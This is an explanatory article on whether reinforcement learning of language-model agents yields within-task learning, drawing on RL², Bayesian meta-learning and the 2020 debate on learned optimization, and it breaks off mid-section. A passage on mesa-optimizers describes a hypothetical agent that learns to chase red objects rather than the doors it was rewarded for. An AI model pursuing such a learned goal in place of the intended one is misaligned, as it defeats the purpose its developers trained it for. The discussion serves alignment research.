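# Does agentic reinforcement learning teach language models to learn within a task?

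## Reinforcement learning, language-model agents and learning without weight changes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment and receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The method became well known through games such as Go and the Atari titles. Developers of language models now use it to train agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running commands, calling software tools or searching the web.

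Reinforcement learning can also produce a program that learns by itself. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (*RL²*, 2016) and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (*Learning to reinforcement learn*, 2016) trained small neural networks on long series of gambling problems, then stopped the training and gave the networks new problems. The networks still improved with experience within each new problem, although their weights no longer changed. It is an open question whether training today's language-model agents has a similar result.

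### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text. Other stages usually follow, so *base model* here means the model just before the reinforcement learning under discussion, even if it has already had training beyond pretraining.

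In reinforcement learning, the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a model that answers questions, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) defines the situation as the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token.

An agent also interacts with an environment. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes coding as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The environment has a true state (all the files, the source code, the running processes) that the agent never sees in full. The agent issues a command, which may change the state, and receives an observation, usually the text that the command printed. The policy picks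 the next command based on all previous commands and observations. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from start to end, and the *reward* is the number that scores it.

That history has to fit into the *context window*, the largest amount of text that the model can take in at once. Golubev and colleagues trained first with a window of about 65,000 tokens and then with 131,000, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models built for a million tokens. The weights do not change in response to a failed command, so the context and any files the agent has written are the only record of what has happened on the current job.

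*Agentic reinforcement learning* trains such an agent over many turns, with rewards for the outcome. It is used in other fields besides coding. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single training protocol that covers code, web search and tool use, with more than 150 simulated software interfaces for tool use.

### One training step on a coding task

The procedure is easy to follow in coding because a machine can check the result. In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a task consists of a written description, an environment in which the code runs, and a verifier. The verifier contains tests that fail on the faulty code and should pass after a correct repair, and tests that already pass and should still pass afterward.

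In an invented example, a library for handling dates reads 02/03 as 3 February even when the user has chosen European order. The prompt contains the bug report and a description of the available tools. The model writes a command to search the code for the parsing function, and the environment runs it and appends the output to the context. The model then edits two lines and runs the tests it has access to. One fails, with an error message that points to a second file. The model edits that file too, reruns the tests and issues a submit command, which ends the episode in Golubev and colleagues' set-up.

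The training software then grades the work with tests that the model has not seen. *Sandman* (2026) describes a production training service that extracts the agent's changes and applies them in a second sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the tests run. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Universe RL*, run the hidden tests in the same container that the agent edited. Both methods produce a single *outcome reward* for the whole episode, typically 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not. Golubev and colleagues also subtract a penalty when an episode runs past a set number of turns. The score comes after the model's last token, so it never enters the context of that attempt.

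A score of 1 means little by itself, since the task may be easy. The training software therefore runs the same task several times under the same policy. Each run, or *rollout*, starts from a fresh copy of the code and the same prompt, without access to the other rollouts. Luo and colleagues use eight rollouts per task, and Golubev and colleagues use ten. The software then compares the scores using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. GRPO and its variants are now the dominant algorithms for training agents, according to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026).

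Suppose four rollouts on the date bug score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The group mean is 0.5. The *advantage* of a rollout is its score minus that mean,

A_i = R_i − mean(R_1, R_2, R_3, R_4),

which gives +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Every token that the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. Leaving aside some scaling, the update then moves the weights in the direction

Σ_i A_i Σ_t ∇ log π(token t of rollout i | all the text before it),

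where π is the policy and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would most increase the (log) probability of that token. So the tokens of the first and fourth rollouts become more probable in the contexts where they occurred, and those of the second and third less probable. Text that came from the environment sits in the context but takes no part in the sum: Luo and colleagues mark only the agent's own tokens as trainable. The algorithm also limits the size of each step. With the settings in *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains agents to write tests and repair code, the update stops pushing a token once its probability has risen by 28% or fallen by 20%.

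The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here 0.5, which would turn the four values into +1, −1, −1 and +1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this division gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, and proposes a version without it. *ExecCritic* also subtracts the mean without dividing. In either version, the model learns nothing from a group with four identical scores because the advantages are all zero. Golubev and colleagues discard such groups.

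A pointless search in a successful rollout gets the same +0.5 as the edit that fixed the bug. Golubev and colleagues identify this as a source of noisy and inefficient updates. Training can separate useful actions from incidental ones only over many tasks and rollouts.

Reinforcement learning still improves success rates on coding tasks. Golubev and colleagues started from a general-purpose model that solved 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts raised this to about 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. The fine-tuned model, at about 20%, is the base model in the sense used here. In Luo and colleagues' coding run, the training success rate rose from about 11% to about 43% in 60 steps.

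Episodes also tend to get longer. The average response in that same run grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens, and the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports that episodes grew from 50 to 130 turns while a coding model was being trained. Longer episodes give an agent more observations, but the counts alone do not show how the agent uses them. An agent that had learned a fixed habit of reading more files and rerunning the tests, because this worked across thousands of training tasks, could produce the same growth as one that had learned to work out from each failure what to try next.

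### Learning with frozen weights

The 2016 experiments used the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines, or arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. The player has a limited number of pulls and has to divide them between trying out arms and returning to the one that has paid best so far. Duan and colleagues drew each arm's payout probability at random between 0 and 1 for every new bandit, so a player that ignores its results will win about half its pulls on average, whichever arms it prefers. To do better, it has to use the results of its earlier pulls on the same bandit.

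Their player was a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. Its input at each step included its last action and the reward that action earned. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the network's weights over many bandits to increase the total winnings on each.

Duan and colleagues then measured the average winnings over 1,000 bandits for each setting. With ten arms and 100 pulls, the trained network won 83.5 times on average, against 49.9 for random play. A player that knew all the probabilities in advance would win about 91. Among the strategies mathematicians had designed for this problem, Thompson sampling (choosing arms by random draws from the current estimates) won 76.7 and an approximation to the Gittins index won 82.8. The Gittins index is optimal for a version of the game with no fixed end, so another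 strategy can do slightly better over 100 pulls.

The network did worse in the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where it scored 438.9 and the Gittins index scored 463.7. To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy directly, and it performed as well as the Gittins index. The network could evidently carry out the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

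Wang and colleagues ran a smaller version with a cleaner control. They trained a recurrent network of 48 units on 20,000 two-armed bandits with 100 pulls each, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new bandits. It performed better than Thompson sampling but worse than the Gittins index. These results come from the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, selected on half of the test bandits and reported on the other half, so they show what the method can achieve more than how a typical run performs. Removing only the reward from the network's input reduced performance to chance. The frozen weights cannot encode which arm of a new bandit is better, so the network has to build up that information in its hidden state from the rewards it receives.

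*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of learning, which it calls the outer loop and the inner loop. *Outer learning* slowly changes the network's weights over many tasks. This trains the network to implement an *inner learning algorithm*, roughly a procedure that uses experience of the current task to improve later actions on it while the weights stay fixed. The inner algorithm need not resemble the outer one, and it was far faster in the paper's experiments. Duan and colleagues named the combination RL² because reinforcement learning produces a second reinforcement learner.

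Much depends on what the network keeps and what it loses. Duan and colleagues group episodes into *trials*, a trial being a series of episodes on the same task instance. From one episode to the next within a trial, the hidden state carries over and the task stays the same, while the environment returns to a starting state. Between trials the hidden state is blank again and a new task begins. The weights persist throughout; the outer algorithm updates them during training, and after training they never change. On the bandits each pull counts as an episode, so the hidden state runs through all 100 pulls and disappears before the next bandit. (Wang and colleagues use the words differently: what they call an episode, a full run on one bandit, is a trial in the terms of Duan and colleagues.)

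A maze experiment in *RL²* illustrates the carry-over. The network had two episodes in the same maze to reach a target whose position it did not know at first. In the best training run, its successful routes through small mazes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. But the network sometimes searched the maze again in the second episode after finding the target in the first.

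The training objective also covers the whole trial. As *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected return of a single episode, whereas RL² maximises the rewards summed over all the episodes of a trial. A detour that reduces reward in the first maze episode can therefore be worthwhile if it increases reward by more in the second.

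A language-model agent's context plays the role that the hidden state played in these networks, and error messages and test results replace the payout as feedback. The question is whether reinforcement learning on coding, tool use and browsing gives such a model an inner learning algorithm, as it did for the small networks of 2016. Higher scores after training could also come from better use of strategies already stored in the weights, or from an ability to learn from context that the model acquired in pretraining.

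## What counts as an inner learning algorithm

To count as having an inner learning algorithm, a network with fixed weights must gain information about the current task that was unavailable to it at the start, and must act better as a result. This information is the value of a *hidden task variable*, an initially unstated fact that differs between task instances and changes which action is best. In the 2016 bandit experiments, the hidden variable was the set of payout probabilities. In a coding task, it might be an undocumented convention in the code.

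Rising success in the course of a task is not enough to show inner learning. A coding agent is more likely to pass the tests at turn 40 than at turn 5 even if it follows a fixed routine, because by turn 40 it has edited some files. A better measure compares the agent with itself. If R_k is the reward at the k-th step or attempt, the gain from experience is

G_k = E[R_k | full history] − E[R_k | history without the informative feedback],

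where E stands for the average over many task instances and everything else about the situation is the same. Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they removed the reward from their network's input and its performance fell to chance.

### Reacting, recognising and retrieving

Some behaviour that looks like inner learning is only a weak form of it, or isn't inner learning at all. A program that plays Pong moves its paddle according to where the ball is, but the ball's position is visible and soon changes, so the program has nothing lasting to learn. A coding agent that always opens the file named in an error message is reactive in the same way, and it treats the tenth error exactly as it treated the first.

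Task recognition is closer to learning within a task. An agent trained on a limited set of tasks may use its early observations to work out which of them it now faces. This meets the definition because it uses experience of the current task, although the agent learns only which known task it is doing.

In *retrieval*, a model recognizes the task and applies a strategy already stored in its weights. A language model can often do this from the prompt alone. In the date-parsing example, the bug report mentions European date order, and a model that has read many such reports may produce the standard repair before running any commands. Its success then doesn't depend on anything that happened during the task, so G_k is zero.

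Suppose instead that the library's loader reads its settings in reverse order, and that no other project does this. The agent changes a setting and sees the opposite of the expected effect. It changes a second one to check, then writes all later settings in reverse order. The agent has no stored repair for this case, so its later edits are right only because of the earlier results.

### The Bayesian account

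Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out what training across many tasks produces if it succeeds completely. Each training run draws a hidden variable θ from some distribution P(θ), and the network then acts without being told θ. Suppose that for every θ there is an expert who knows θ and acts accordingly, and that training penalises the network whenever its action probabilities differ from the expert's. The network cannot simply copy the expert, because it does not know which expert it is facing. Its best option is to average over the experts, giving each a weight equal to the probability of its θ in the light of the history so far:

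π(a | h) ≈ Σ_θ P(θ | h) · π*_θ(a | h).

Here h is the history of actions and observations, π*_θ is the expert for θ, and P(θ | h) is the *posterior*, the probability of θ after seeing h. Training has built the result of this calculation into the way the network responds to its inputs, so the network does not need to carry it out explicitly. Ortega and colleagues call this amortising the calculation.

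A bandit with two arms shows how this works. One arm pays out with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, but the player does not know which is which. There are two hypotheses, "A is better" and "B is better", each with probability 0.5 at the start. The player pulls A. If it wins,

P(A is better | win on A) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and if it loses,

P(A is better | loss on A) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

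Only the payout changes the posterior. The player chose A without knowing θ, so the choice itself is not evidence that A is better.

Every later result multiplies or divides the odds by four. Two wins on A put the odds at 16 to 1 in its favour, and a win followed by a loss returns them to even. A loss on B counts the same as a win on A, so the player needs to remember only the number of results that favour A minus the number that favour B. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*, and the theory predicts that a trained network's memory will hold one. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network of 20 memory cells to predict tosses of a coin with unknown bias. The best prediction after n tosses, with n_H heads among them, is (n_H + 1)/(n + 2), so only the counts matter. When they plotted the network's memory states, the pattern closely resembled the grid of head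 and tail counts that the theory predicts.

The averaging formula describes a network that learns from experts, and a network that learns from reward should behave differently. After one win on A, a player following the formula pulls A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, which is Thompson sampling. But a pull of A now wins with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a pull of B with probability 0.32, so a player who wants to win should pull A every time. Mixing the two arms lowers the chance of winning to about 0.61.

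Ortega and colleagues treat training on reward as a separate case. The ideal policy, which they call *Bayes-optimal*, picks the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, given the history and the remaining time. They consider it far harder to learn than Thompson sampling, because finding it means solving an equation for the value of each action that accounts for all later choices. The policy still depends on the posterior, and it sometimes accepts a lower reward now for information that increases later rewards. It never needs to do this in the bandit above, since pulling either arm is equally informative. This case includes both the networks of 2016 and the language-model agents that train on outcome rewards.

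All of this holds only if the network can represent the best policy, the training algorithm finds it, and new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Ortega and colleagues describe the assumption that training reaches the optimum as very strong.

### Trained networks compared with the ideal

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). They chose ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 steps, for which the Bayes-optimal behaviour can be calculated. They trained ten recurrent networks per task and compared them with the Bayes-optimal agent over 500 episodes.

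On the prediction tasks, the researchers gave the trained network and the ideal agent the same observations and measured how far apart their predicted probabilities were. On the bandit tasks, several policies can be equally good, so they compared rewards instead. The trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the ideal agent in both cases. Training runs that differed early on ended at the same behaviour.

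Similar behaviour could still come from different internal workings, so Mikulik and colleagues also tried to translate between the two agents' memories. The ideal agent's memory holds the sufficient statistic, such as the number of wins and losses on each arm. They trained a small separate network to map each memory state of the recurrent network to a state of the ideal agent. They let the ideal agent act from the translated state and checked whether it did what the recurrent network would have done. If the translation preserves both states and outputs, one agent can *simulate* the other.

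Translating the trained network's states into the ideal agent's worked almost perfectly, but translating in the other direction left noticeable errors in the outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks store more information than they need. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the ideal agent in the same state, but they may put a trained network in two different states, since training doesn't reward it for discarding the order. No function can then map the ideal agent's single state to both of the network's states.

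In one control, they tested untrained networks and found that even these had memory states that translated well on the bandits. They explain that a large random recurrent network tends to give every input history its own state, so the information is already there for a translator to extract. Finding task information inside a network therefore does not show that the network uses it, and the match in outputs is stronger evidence than the comparison of memories.

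The experiment is good evidence that inner learning can be close to ideal when the tasks are small and training converges. It is weaker evidence about harder problems. Duan and colleagues' network did worse than the Gittins index on bandit problems with 50 arms, and Mikulik and colleagues leave open what kind of solutions training finds when it does not reach the optimum. *Meta-learned models of cognition* nevertheless bases a research programme in psychology on the link between this kind of training and Bayes-optimal learning.

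### Learning, or only a policy that depends on history?

In 2020, AI safety researchers argued over whether results like these should be called "learning". In 2018, the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind had trained recurrent networks with reinforcement learning on series of related tasks and reported that a second learning algorithm emerged in the networks' activity. Adam Scholl, who had summarised this work, saw it as tentative evidence that training readily produces optimisers nobody intended to build.

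Rohin Shah replied that the result follows from elementary theory. The agent in a bandit problem isn't told which arm is better, so the best policy has to take past payouts into account. Reinforcement learning usually finds a nearly optimal policy for a problem this simple. Shah argued that we should therefore expect the network to try the arms and then settle on one, just as we expect a Pong program to use the ball's position. He granted that one could describe the network either as conditioning on its observations or as running a learning algorithm, but he denied that the second description told us anything new.

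Scholl answered that the researchers seemed surprised, although most had published on machine learning before, and that Duan and colleagues had described their own network in much the same terms. His summary also covered one of the 2018 experiments, in which the payout probabilities alternated between stable and volatile periods. With its weights fixed, the network adjusted its choices faster in the volatile periods, and its effective learning rate was far from that of the algorithm that had trained it. This network's policy does depend on history, but that description leaves out how the network learns, which an experimenter can measure.

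Another participant suggested that a crude rule might be enough, such as usually repeating whichever action had brought the most reward over the last ten steps. A defender of the stronger reading replied that the networks appear to track the statistics a Bayesian agent would need. Mikulik and colleagues later found that their small networks do track these statistics, at least where the output comparison supports this.

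A further reply placed the cases on a scale, using the example of a weather forecaster. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a forecaster that expects a second rainy day has learned only a fact about the weather. But the typical length of a rainy spell could drift over time, and then the kind of pattern could change too, with rain sometimes alternating with sun and sometimes coming in long runs. A model that keeps forecasting well under these conditions has to work out the current pattern from recent days, and it begins to resemble a general learning algorithm. There is no clear point on the scale where a good model becomes a learner. Several participants called the lower end "task location", meaning that the system finds out which known situation it is in, and the upper end "task learning".

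Shah's objection holds if "inner learning algorithm" covers any policy that depends on history. Every competent policy does when part of the situation is hidden, so it proves little that a coding agent's next command depends on the output of the last one. But policies that depend on history can differ greatly in how much it improves their performance, and on which tasks.

### A graded test

It therefore makes more sense to ask how much inner learning a network does than whether it does any. The size of the gain from experience is one part of the answer, and the bandit with payouts of 0.8 and 0.2 gives exact numbers for it. A player who sticks with one arm wins half the time on average. Another simple rule is to stay after a win and switch after a loss, which requires memory of the last pull only. The Bayes-optimal player uses all the results so far. Their chances of winning on each pull are:

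| Pull | Always the same arm | Stay after a win, switch after a loss | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2nd | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4th | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 10th | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| In the long run | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The stay-or-switch rule satisfies the definition because it improves with experience, but it stops improving after a single pull. After five wins and one loss on A, it switches to B, although the odds are then 256 to 1 that A is better. A test that covers only the first two pulls could not distinguish the rule from the ideal player. How performance improves matters as well as whether it does, and seeing this takes several rounds of feedback.

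On bandit problems with ten arms, Duan and colleagues' network closed about four-fifths of the gap in reward between playing at random and knowing each arm's payoff probability.

The answer also depends on how new the task is compared with the training tasks. In the two-hypothesis bandit, the only new thing is which of two known cases applies. Duan and colleagues' test bandits were newer, because their exact payout probabilities had almost certainly never occurred in training, but they came from the same family as the training bandits. A bandit in which each payout also depends on the previous pull would be newer still for a network trained only on independent arms. In coding, tasks might range from a common bug in an unfamiliar project to a programming language whose rules the agent has to discover by running programs.

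The theory gives the least support when a network meets inputs that never occurred in training, including sequences longer than those it was trained on. Ortega and colleagues note that its behaviour then depends on how well it happens to generalise. Mikulik and colleagues show episodes in which networks trained on 20 steps continued to behave sensibly for 30, but this is a small extension of a familiar task.

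The strongest evidence of inner learning is a large gain from experience on a new kind of task. A small gain on a familiar task is the weakest evidence, and a high score on a familiar task with no gain from experience suggests retrieval. Pretraining text covers so much that it is hard to show a task is new to a language model, so researchers need tasks built for this purpose.

### Can a transformer be a learner?

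The networks discussed so far were recurrent and stored what they had learned in a hidden state. Most current language models are transformers, which compute each token from the text in their context. A standard transformer has no separate memory that it updates from one token to the next, so one might object that it never learns during a task and only reprocesses the whole context for each token.

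The usual answer is that a recurrent network's hidden state is itself a function of the history. If the state after history h is m = F(h), a large enough transformer that can see all of h can compute the same policy as one that acts on m. Neither network could learn within a task without access to earlier steps, as when a transformer sees only one token at a time or a recurrent network's hidden state is erased at every step. The definition above concerns how a network uses its experience, so it does not matter whether the network keeps a running summary or recomputes it each time.

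The equivalence fails when computation is limited and the network has private information. In a counterexample from the 2020 discussion, a player picks a random number z, announces f(z), and must later reveal z. The function f is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A recurrent network can hold z in its hidden state, but a transformer that sees only f(z) would have to reverse f. The transformer would not have to do this if the random bits that produced z were also in its context.

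Language-model agents can similarly avoid the problem by writing down intermediate conclusions. An agent that has inferred the reversed settings can note them in its context and use the note later, instead of inferring them again from the raw output. So recomputation does not rule out inner learning, but it makes the learning depend on what remains in the context and how much the model can work out from it per token.

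### Learning is not the same as search or having a goal

Scholl's worry was about optimisers, and an optimiser is something more specific than a learner. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective which the system explicitly represents. When training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call the network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".)

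Under this definition, a system's behaviour cannot show whether it is an optimiser, because that depends on its internal structure. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well. Its designer searched for ways to do that, but the cap itself does not search.

Inner learning and learned search can occur together, but neither implies the other. The bandit player who keeps a single running count learns as well as possible, yet it only adds or subtracts one after each pull and chooses A when the count is positive. It doesn't compare plans or represent reward. A route planner with a complete map searches through thousands of paths but learns nothing from driving them. An agent that builds a map of an unknown maze and plans on it might do both.

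Hubinger and colleagues named the work of Duan, Wang and their colleagues as the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. In the 2020 discussion, however, Evan Hubinger agreed with Shah that Botvinick's results were not evidence about internal structure and so provided little information about mesa-optimization. Part of the disagreement was over the word "search", which some participants used to cover almost any adaptive behaviour. Shah pointed out that on the broadest use, every generally intelligent agent would be a mesa-optimizer by definition, so no experiment could make that more or less likely.

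Whether an agent has a goal of its own is a separate question from whether it has an inner learning algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might go to the doors or to the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, it competently pursues something other than what the training rewarded. An agent with a strong inner learning algorithm could go wrong in this way, quickly working out the layout of each new maze and using it to reach the red objects. So could an agent that learns nothing within the maze and heads for whatever red it can see.

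## The argument that ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions

Duan, Wang and their colleagues designed their training to produce networks that learn within a task. Others have since argued that nobody has to aim for this result, because ordinary reinforcement learning already provides the right conditions. If so, developers who train a language model on coding tasks should expect an inner learning algorithm as a by-product.

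### Three premises about the brain

The earliest version of the argument comes from Botvinick's group at DeepMind, which ran its 2018 experiments to support a theory of the brain. In this theory, the chemical messenger dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex much as an outer algorithm trains a network. The group started from three premises. The prefrontal cortex and connected regions form a recurrent network, whose inputs include information about recent actions and rewards. Reinforcement learning adjusts the strength of the network's connections. An animal faces a series of related tasks, so it has to keep working out what the current one requires. The group claimed that these conditions are together enough for a second learning algorithm to appear in the network's activity.

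Scholl's summary, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, shortens the list to a system with memory, reinforcement learning that trains its weights, and a sequence of similar inputs. It leaves out the information about actions and rewards, which the group considered essential. This information can take different forms. When the researchers replaced the reward input with the reward prediction error (the difference between the actual and the expected reward), the network behaved much as before. They suggested that any signal closely correlated with reward would work, such as the taste of juice for a monkey. An error message might serve this purpose for a coding agent that never sees its score.

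"Sufficient" seems too strong even for the group's own experiments. In one of them, the network chose six times between two unfamiliar images, with the same image earning a reward each time, and then saw a new pair. The researchers trained 50 copies of the network, and only 14 reached top performance by choosing correctly from the second choice onward. The network also had to keep a simulated screen in view, so some of the other 36 may have failed for reasons unrelated to inner learning.

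### The four ingredients

Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post by an AI safety company, extends the claim to nearly all reinforcement learning. It lists four ingredients for RL²:

- observations that correlate with reward
- observations that correlate with the agent's past actions
- a memory that lasts from one step to the next
- training on a distribution of tasks

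The invented library that reads its settings in reverse order shows what each ingredient contributes. Observations that correlate with reward, such as test results, let the agent recognise whether it is getting closer to a solution. Observations that correlate with its actions let it connect a change in the results with the setting it has just edited. To judge the edit, the agent has to represent what is peculiar to this library, because an edit that is wrong here can be right in another. Memory keeps that information available, so the agent can refine it with each further edit. The distribution of tasks makes all this useful, because if every library in training reversed its settings, the weights could store the habit of writing them in reverse.

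Conjecture argues that these are the default conditions of training. Agents usually observe their environment, see how it changes after they act, and earn reward in particular states of it. In most realistic tasks the agent can't observe everything, so the most capable agents will usually have a memory. A network without one can sometimes store information in its environment instead, as a person leaves a note on the fridge, although this is harder to learn. Conjecture also argues that most tasks that look like a single task are a narrow distribution of tasks. It concludes that RL² is close to inevitable in most interesting settings.

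Conjecture treats bandit problems as an exception. The player in a bandit problem sees only the payout, so in the clearest demonstrations of RL² the researchers had to supply these observations themselves. Those demonstrations therefore cannot show how often other environments supply them.

### Does inner learning need all four?

Two of the ingredients are clearly necessary: some record of earlier steps, whether inside the network or outside it, and tasks that vary.

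The two requirements about observations are less exact. The agent needs observations that carry information about the hidden task variable, and correlation with reward is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. For example, a lamp beside a two-armed bandit might turn red after the first pull if arm A is better and green if arm B is better. A player who pulls at random wins equally often under both colours, so the lamp's colour does not correlate with reward, but it shows which arm is better. A message that both arms are paying well today does correlate with reward, but it doesn't help the player choose between them.

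An agent also does not always have to observe its own actions. Ortega and colleagues' network learned the bias of each coin from tosses that its predictions did not influence. An agent needs to know its past actions when the meaning of the evidence depends on them. For example, a player that chooses one of two arms at random, without knowing which, cannot learn from a win which arm is better.

### Why the ingredients are not sufficient

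All four ingredients can be present while a fixed policy is still the best one. Take a bandit in which arm A always pays 0. Arm B pays +1 on every pull in a quarter of the bandits and −1 on every pull in the rest. The player sees its actions and payouts, remembers them, and meets a new bandit each time. If it tries B once and then stays with whichever arm is better, its expected total over T pulls is

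¼ · T − ¾ · 1 = (T − 3)/4.

A player who always pulls A gets 0. With ten pulls, trying B gains 1.75 on average. With two pulls, it loses 0.25 on average, so the best policy is to pull A both times, whatever the bandit. The hidden variable still changes which arm is better, and a single pull of B would reveal it, but too few pulls remain to benefit from knowing. Adaptation must therefore also earn more reward in training than a fixed policy does, and none of the four ingredients guarantees this.

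Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out a noisier version of this problem. One arm again pays 0. The other has an average payout μ, which they draw for each bandit from a normal distribution centred on −1, and its individual payouts scatter around μ. The best strategy is to try the uncertain arm n times and then commit to one arm for good. Its expected total is

−n + E[(T − n) · μ · p(μ̂ > 0)],

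where μ̂ is the player's estimate of μ after n tries. The first term is the price of exploring. The second is what the uncertain arm brings in over the remaining pulls, weighted by the chance that the player chooses it.

Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between conditions in which the best n is above zero and conditions in which it is zero. Exploring isn't worthwhile if the uncertain arm is hardly ever the better one, or if the rewards are so noisy that the player would learn which arm is better too late to benefit. In the second case, a fixed habit is best even though the knowledge would be valuable. A longer series of pulls makes exploring worthwhile in more cases.

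Lange and Sprekeler then trained small recurrent networks by the RL² method across a range of these conditions. The networks fell into the same two groups, and the boundary between them moved with the number of pulls as the theory predicted. Close to the boundary, on the side where learning is optimal, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting point. Some explored and learned, while others never pulled the uncertain arm. The same training can therefore produce either a network that learns or one that follows a fixed habit, at least when the advantage of learning is small.

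The amount of time had a similar effect in a maze with three rewards. The smallest reward was always in the same place, and the two larger ones moved from maze to maze. Networks with little time in each maze repeatedly walked straight to the small reward. With more time, they learned to search for the medium reward and eventually for the largest. Lange and Sprekeler also found that networks performed worse when tested with more or less time than in training.

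A large incentive to learn within a task does not guarantee that training will teach it, either. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduced a video game in which the player dips stones into potions to make the stones more valuable. The rules for what each potion does, called a chemistry, stay the same for ten attempts and then change. There are 167,424 possible chemistries, but they share some structure, such as potions that come in pairs with opposite effects. The team included Botvinick and several others from the 2018 work.

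One agent had a transformer memory and received its previous action and reward as inputs. It scored 156 points on average over the ten attempts. A simple program that applied potions at random until a stone reached its highest value scored 146. An ideal player that started without knowing the chemistry and inferred it by Bayesian reasoning scored 284, only four points less than a player who knew the chemistry in advance. Inner learning would have nearly doubled the agent's score, but training did not produce it. Problems with perception or motor control cannot explain this, because the agent scored 155 on a version that replaced the 3D scene with a list of symbols.

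*A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports significant improvements on the symbolic version with an agent that uses a model of its environment to plan while it plays, so the problem was not beyond reinforcement learning. This suggests a further condition on the training method. Even when the incentive exists, the outer algorithm has to be able to find the policy that benefits from it.

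The four ingredients are therefore best read as making an inner learning algorithm possible, without guaranteeing that it is the best policy or that training reaches it. The 2018 premises were more demanding about the tasks than Conjecture's list. They described a series of tasks that *require* the learner to keep inferring and adjusting, which provides an incentive for inner learning that "a distribution of tasks" alone does not.

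### Is every single task a distribution of tasks?

The claim that the ingredients are present by default depends most on the last one, a distribution of tasks, because many reinforcement-learning agents train on what looks like one task. Conjecture responds that even in a single maze, the agent has to cope with a range of situations, which Conjecture counts as a distribution of tasks. The agent may start from a random position or with its memory in a random state. If its policy involves chance, it can also reach the same spot by different routes, with different memories of how it got there.

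These kinds of variation differ in how much the agent has to learn. If the agent can see where it starts, a fixed rule that assigns a move to every position solves the maze from anywhere. The agent has to infer its starting position only if it cannot see it and several places look alike. It then has to walk around until it works out where it is. This is learning only in a weak sense, because the agent's weights already describe the maze.

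A random memory state contains no information about the maze, so the best response is to ignore it. The same is usually true of the route the agent took to a given spot. If the agent knows its position and the layout never changes, its route doesn't affect where it should go next. The gain from experience, G_k, would then be zero.

So the step shows that nearly all training includes variation, but not that the variation concerns hidden facts that change the best action. Conjecture calls this step "somewhat pedantic" and uses it to argue that the boundary between RL² and mere adaptation during a task is blurred. That more modest conclusion is sound, but it means that "almost every agent does RL²" is plausible only if RL² includes the weakest cases, such as an agent finding its position on a map it already knows.

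### The Adaptive Agent

In the fullest test so far, researchers deliberately supplied the conditions at large scale. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained DeepMind's Adaptive Agent in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a goal and a set of rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and leave a purple cube behind. The researchers could hide some or all of these rules, so the agent had to discover them by experiment. They took the idea for the rules from Alchemy.

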